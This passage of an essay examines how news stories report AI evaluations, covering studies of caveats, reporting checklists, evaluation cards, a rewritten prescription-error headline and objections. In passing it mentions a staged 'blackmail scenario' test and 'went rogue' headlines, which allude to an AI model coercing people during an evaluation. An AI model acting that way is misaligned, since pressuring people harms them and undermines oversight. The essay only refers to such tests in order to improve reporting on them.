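Caveats can convey caution without making a story less interesting, although editors often worry that they bore readers. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested this by showing people short science stories with and without a caveat at the end. On a scale from 0 to 100, a general line about the need for more research lowered readers' impression of the scientists' confidence by about 14 points, and a more specific caveat lowered it by about 19. Neither affected how interesting readers found the story. In a later experiment,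 a more appealing topic raised interest by 10 points, while a caveat changed it by 0.2. Trainee journalists also judged newsworthiness in the same research, but there were only 29 of them, so that part is much less certain.

In one of the experiments, readers thought the scientists were less confident when the researchers introduced an irrelevant fact with words such as "One caveat to the findings". A stock caveat such as "experts urge caution" could therefore make readers doubt the office-network result without telling them about the password. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock phrases such as "a single study showed" can also convey too much certainty.

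Expressing uncertainty may put readers off more on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research. When a person's post was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for them, it got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment with 292 people, participants were also less willing to share uncertain versions of a message and trusted them less. The versions differed starkly, with "unequivocally demonstrates" in one and "might potentially" in the other. Bott and colleagues put the caveat at the end of a full story, where it may do less harm.

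Much of what AI stories leave out can be stated without hedging. For example, "Given a password, the AI got into 12 of 20 test networks" is a confident sentence that includes the main condition. Neither set of experiments gives much reason to think readers would find it dull.

### Proposals for AI

The remedies below apply at different points between the evaluation and the reader. None has been tested in a trial like the one for press releases.

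| Remedy | What it would change | Cost | Who must cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting standards | The testers' report | Staff time just before a launch | Developers, and outside bodies that check secret details |
| Evaluation cards with a guide for journalists | The reporter's check of a score | Upkeep of a database, then minutes per story | Organisations that publish results, and reporters |
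| Oxford checklist | The test itself | Slower design and extra experiments | People who build benchmarks |
| Rapid expert comment | The first news story | A staffed office and experts' time | Experts who can answer within hours |
| Style guidance on motives | Headlines and verbs | Very little | Headline writers and news agencies |
| Reporter training | The first story and its editing | Staff time and course fees | Editors and funders |
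| Newsrooms' own tests | The source of the result | Repeated work for each new model | Newsrooms willing to share the work |

Reporting standards could have the widest effect, because all later coverage depends on the testers' report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the margin of error and how well people do on the same test. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an outside body, which vouches for it in the report.

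Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the list. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, including one that requires companies to state what result would have changed their conclusion. The gaps could easily have misled a reporter. For example, OpenAI's report gave its model o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology skills, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one answer. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

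Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. It left out the scores of human experts, which the model beat on three of six tests. Both omissions made a model look less capable than it was, so better reporting would correct understatement as well as hype. For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a similar standard, VERSIO-AI, for stating which model version researchers tested and how.

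A full report of a badly designed test is still misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, ends with a checklist for test designers. The checklist's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The review describes GSM8K as a generally valid test of school maths but calls for more clarity when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning". Reporters can check this without statistics by comparing the skill named in a headline with a few of the test's questions.

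Journalists can't fix some problems with evaluations, even with a checklist. Five developers of safety benchmarks described two such problems in interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They said it is hard to get people to agree on what counts as unsafe, and unclear what to do when a test doesn't carry over to real use. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are.

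Forms that testers have to fill in by hand have mostly gone unused, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built the system described in *Evaluation Cards*, which gathers published results automatically and covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the system, describes a three-minute check. A reporter looks up the model, sees whether anyone besides its developer reported the score, and checks whether rival models were given the same version of the test. The guide also warns that a blank entry means nobody reported a result, not that the model failed.

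The check will usually find that only one party has reported a result, as is the case for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reporters can still usefully tell readers this. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The cards are much less useful for staged tests such as the blackmail scenario, where the meaning of a result depends on the plot. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, so it isn't clear that reporters would use the system.

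In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) want to reach the public directly with "AI nutrition labels" that summarise how a model treats its users. A label could leave out the conditions under which a result holds, as headlines do, but these labels would link to the underlying conversations.

Rapid comment services address the shortage of outside voices in coverage. Britain's Science Media Centre saves reporters some time by helping them get expert quotes on science stories. A similar service for AI evaluations would need people who can read a system card on launch day and have no contract with the developer, and there may not be many of them.

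Style guidance is the easiest remedy. The Associated Press already issues some, but nobody seems to have tested whether avoiding "went rogue" changes what readers believe. Readers miss some differences in causal wording, so a rule could easily enforce distinctions that only editors notice. A useful rule would probably require reporters to replace "rogue" with what the testers told the system to do and which limits it broke.

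Training is meant to correct the habits that lead to bad headlines. *Science Editing* (2021), a handbook for editors, attributes overhyped headlines partly to reporters and editors who don't appreciate how slowly science advances. Courses may help, but Adams and colleagues cite studies in which students who had taken classes in research design still struggled to tell strong designs from weak ones. A short list of questions for reporters to ask testers might work better than general courses.

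Newsrooms can also test AI products themselves. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) tested OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had better visual reasoning and found a slight improvement in working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken. Bellingcat, an investigative outlet, found that GPT-5 was much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where photos were taken. A reporter with both results could write something more useful than OpenAI's launch post. But careful testing takes a lot of work, newsrooms can't easily share confidential material, and few could safely test for dangerous abilities such as hacking a bank.

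### Rewriting a misleading story

Suppose a developer called Larkmoor wants to know whether its model can spot mistakes in prescriptions. Its staff write 50 invented prescriptions and plant one mistake in each. They tell the model to expect exactly one mistake every time, and it finds 41. Pharmacists who get the same prescriptions and instructions find 38. A news site reports:

> **AI beats pharmacists at catching deadly prescription errors**
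>
> Artificial intelligence is now better than trained pharmacists at spotting dangerous mistakes in prescriptions, a study has found.

Nothing in the test shows that the errors were deadly, or that AI in general can do this. The gap is three prescriptions. The model's true success rate on prescriptions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%, and the pharmacists' from 63% to 86% (95% Wilson intervals). A fairer version is not much longer:

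> **AI about level with pharmacists at finding planted errors, maker says**
>
> In a test by its developer, Larkmoor, an AI model found 41 of 50 mistakes planted in invented prescriptions and pharmacists found 38, a gap that could easily be chance. Both were told to expect one mistake in each prescription.

The new sentence gives the task, the conditions, the success rate, the uncertainty and who ran the test. A second sentence should explain why the instruction matters. Most prescriptions in a real pharmacy are correct, so a model set up to find a mistake in every one might raise constant false alarms, which this test couldn't measure.

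"AI misses one in five prescription errors" would also mislead readers, because it omits that the pharmacists missed more. The reporter could write the better version only if Larkmoor had published the instructions and the pharmacists' score, the kind of detail STREAM recommends reporting.

### Objections

Many reporters would say they have an hour, not a day, which is a good reason to improve the documents they copy from. A developer could put the five facts in the first paragraph of its announcement, and a news agency could keep them in a story that dozens of papers will run. With one more clause in its July story, for instance, dpa would have told readers of many German papers about OpenAI's reduced safeguards, without any extra work for local editors.

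Paywalls are harder to address because careful reporting costs money, and people who don't subscribe may see only the headline and someone else's free rewrite. Putting the evaluation's main condition in the headline and opening sentence helps, because many sites show those to everyone.

The same step helps people who read only the headline. The press-release trial suggests that headline writers use careful wording when the release does. A headline can't include every detail, but it has room for "in test". The Twitter study suggests that careful headlines get a few percent fewer shares, which seems acceptable.

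Even with more careful reporting, companies would control much of the evidence because they choose which tests to publish. CJR cites a study that found OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tried many versions of their models on a popular ranking site and released only the best scores. Reporters can't work out the unpublished scores from the published ones, but they can ask how many versions a company tried and report any refusal to answer. They can also repeat some tests once a model is on sale. For unreleased models, they depend on the developer or on evaluators it has given access, unless a law requires disclosure.

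The last objection is that many outside experts on AI testing rely on the same companies for access or income. Health news has this problem too. In one sample that Bossema and colleagues cite, more than half of the comments from "independent" experts involved an academic conflict of interest, and a third involved a financial one. Reporters should at least disclose these ties.

It also helps to ask outsiders questions they can answer without special access. A statistician with no connection to AI could say that the gap between 41 and 38 is negligible. Asking testers about the main weakness of their own work is useful too. In another experiment that Bossema and colleagues cite, readers trusted researchers more when the researchers voiced doubts about their own study, and less when the doubts came from outsiders.
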